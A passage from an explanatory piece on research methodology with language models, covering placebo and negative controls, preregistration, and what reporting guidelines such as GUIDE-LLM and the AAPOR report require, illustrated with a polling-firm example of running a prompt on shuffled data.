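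A placebo can also contain the effect it is supposed to lack. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) discusses whether scientists publish more after they start using language models. One kind of placebo marks papers at random and uses the marks to date each scientist's "adoption". If language models increase output, a random mark is most likely to fall in the productive period after real adoption, so the placebo shows a rise as well. Real adopters were overrepresented by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 among the scientists the placebo counted as adopters. The polling firm would make a similar mistake if it used the top and bottom halves of a file sorted by region as placebo groups.

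A written plan makes many of these problems easier to avoid or detect. It should contain the prompt, the model version, the scoring rule, the number of runs, the size of difference the positive control must detect, and what the analyst will do if a control fails. In experiments by He and colleagues, fixing each analysis before its data arrived kept false positives near 5%, which suggests that committing to a plan in advance is effective.

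### What reporting guidelines ask for

Current guidelines ask researchers to describe how they used a model and whether people checked its output, but the main ones do not ask for negative controls. *GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), introduced in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026, is a checklist for the behavioural and social sciences. It asks for the exact prompts, the number of runs, whether the model had persistent memory and how people validated the output. Researchers must also state whether they planned changes to the prompt in advance or made them in response to interim results, which would reveal some of the searching described above. Reporting the cost of computing is optional.

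Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, set out four criteria: whether the model does the intended task, how well it does it, whether small changes alter the result, and whether repeated runs agree. They tell researchers to set performance thresholds before starting and require them to disclose whether and how they validated the output, but deliberately prescribe no validation method. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, revised in June 2026, call for baselines, records of each session and validation against human judgement. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* offers a checklist that researchers can use for preregistration, with items on agreement between models and changes between model versions.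 *COREQ+LLM*, for qualitative research, is still being developed in consultation with 141 experts.

Researchers could therefore follow the full GUIDE-LLM checklist without ever running the model on data that contain no effect. They can still report such a run under validation. The polling firm would need only one sentence: "We ran the same prompt on 59 copies of the data with shuffled regions, and the model reported a difference in one of them."
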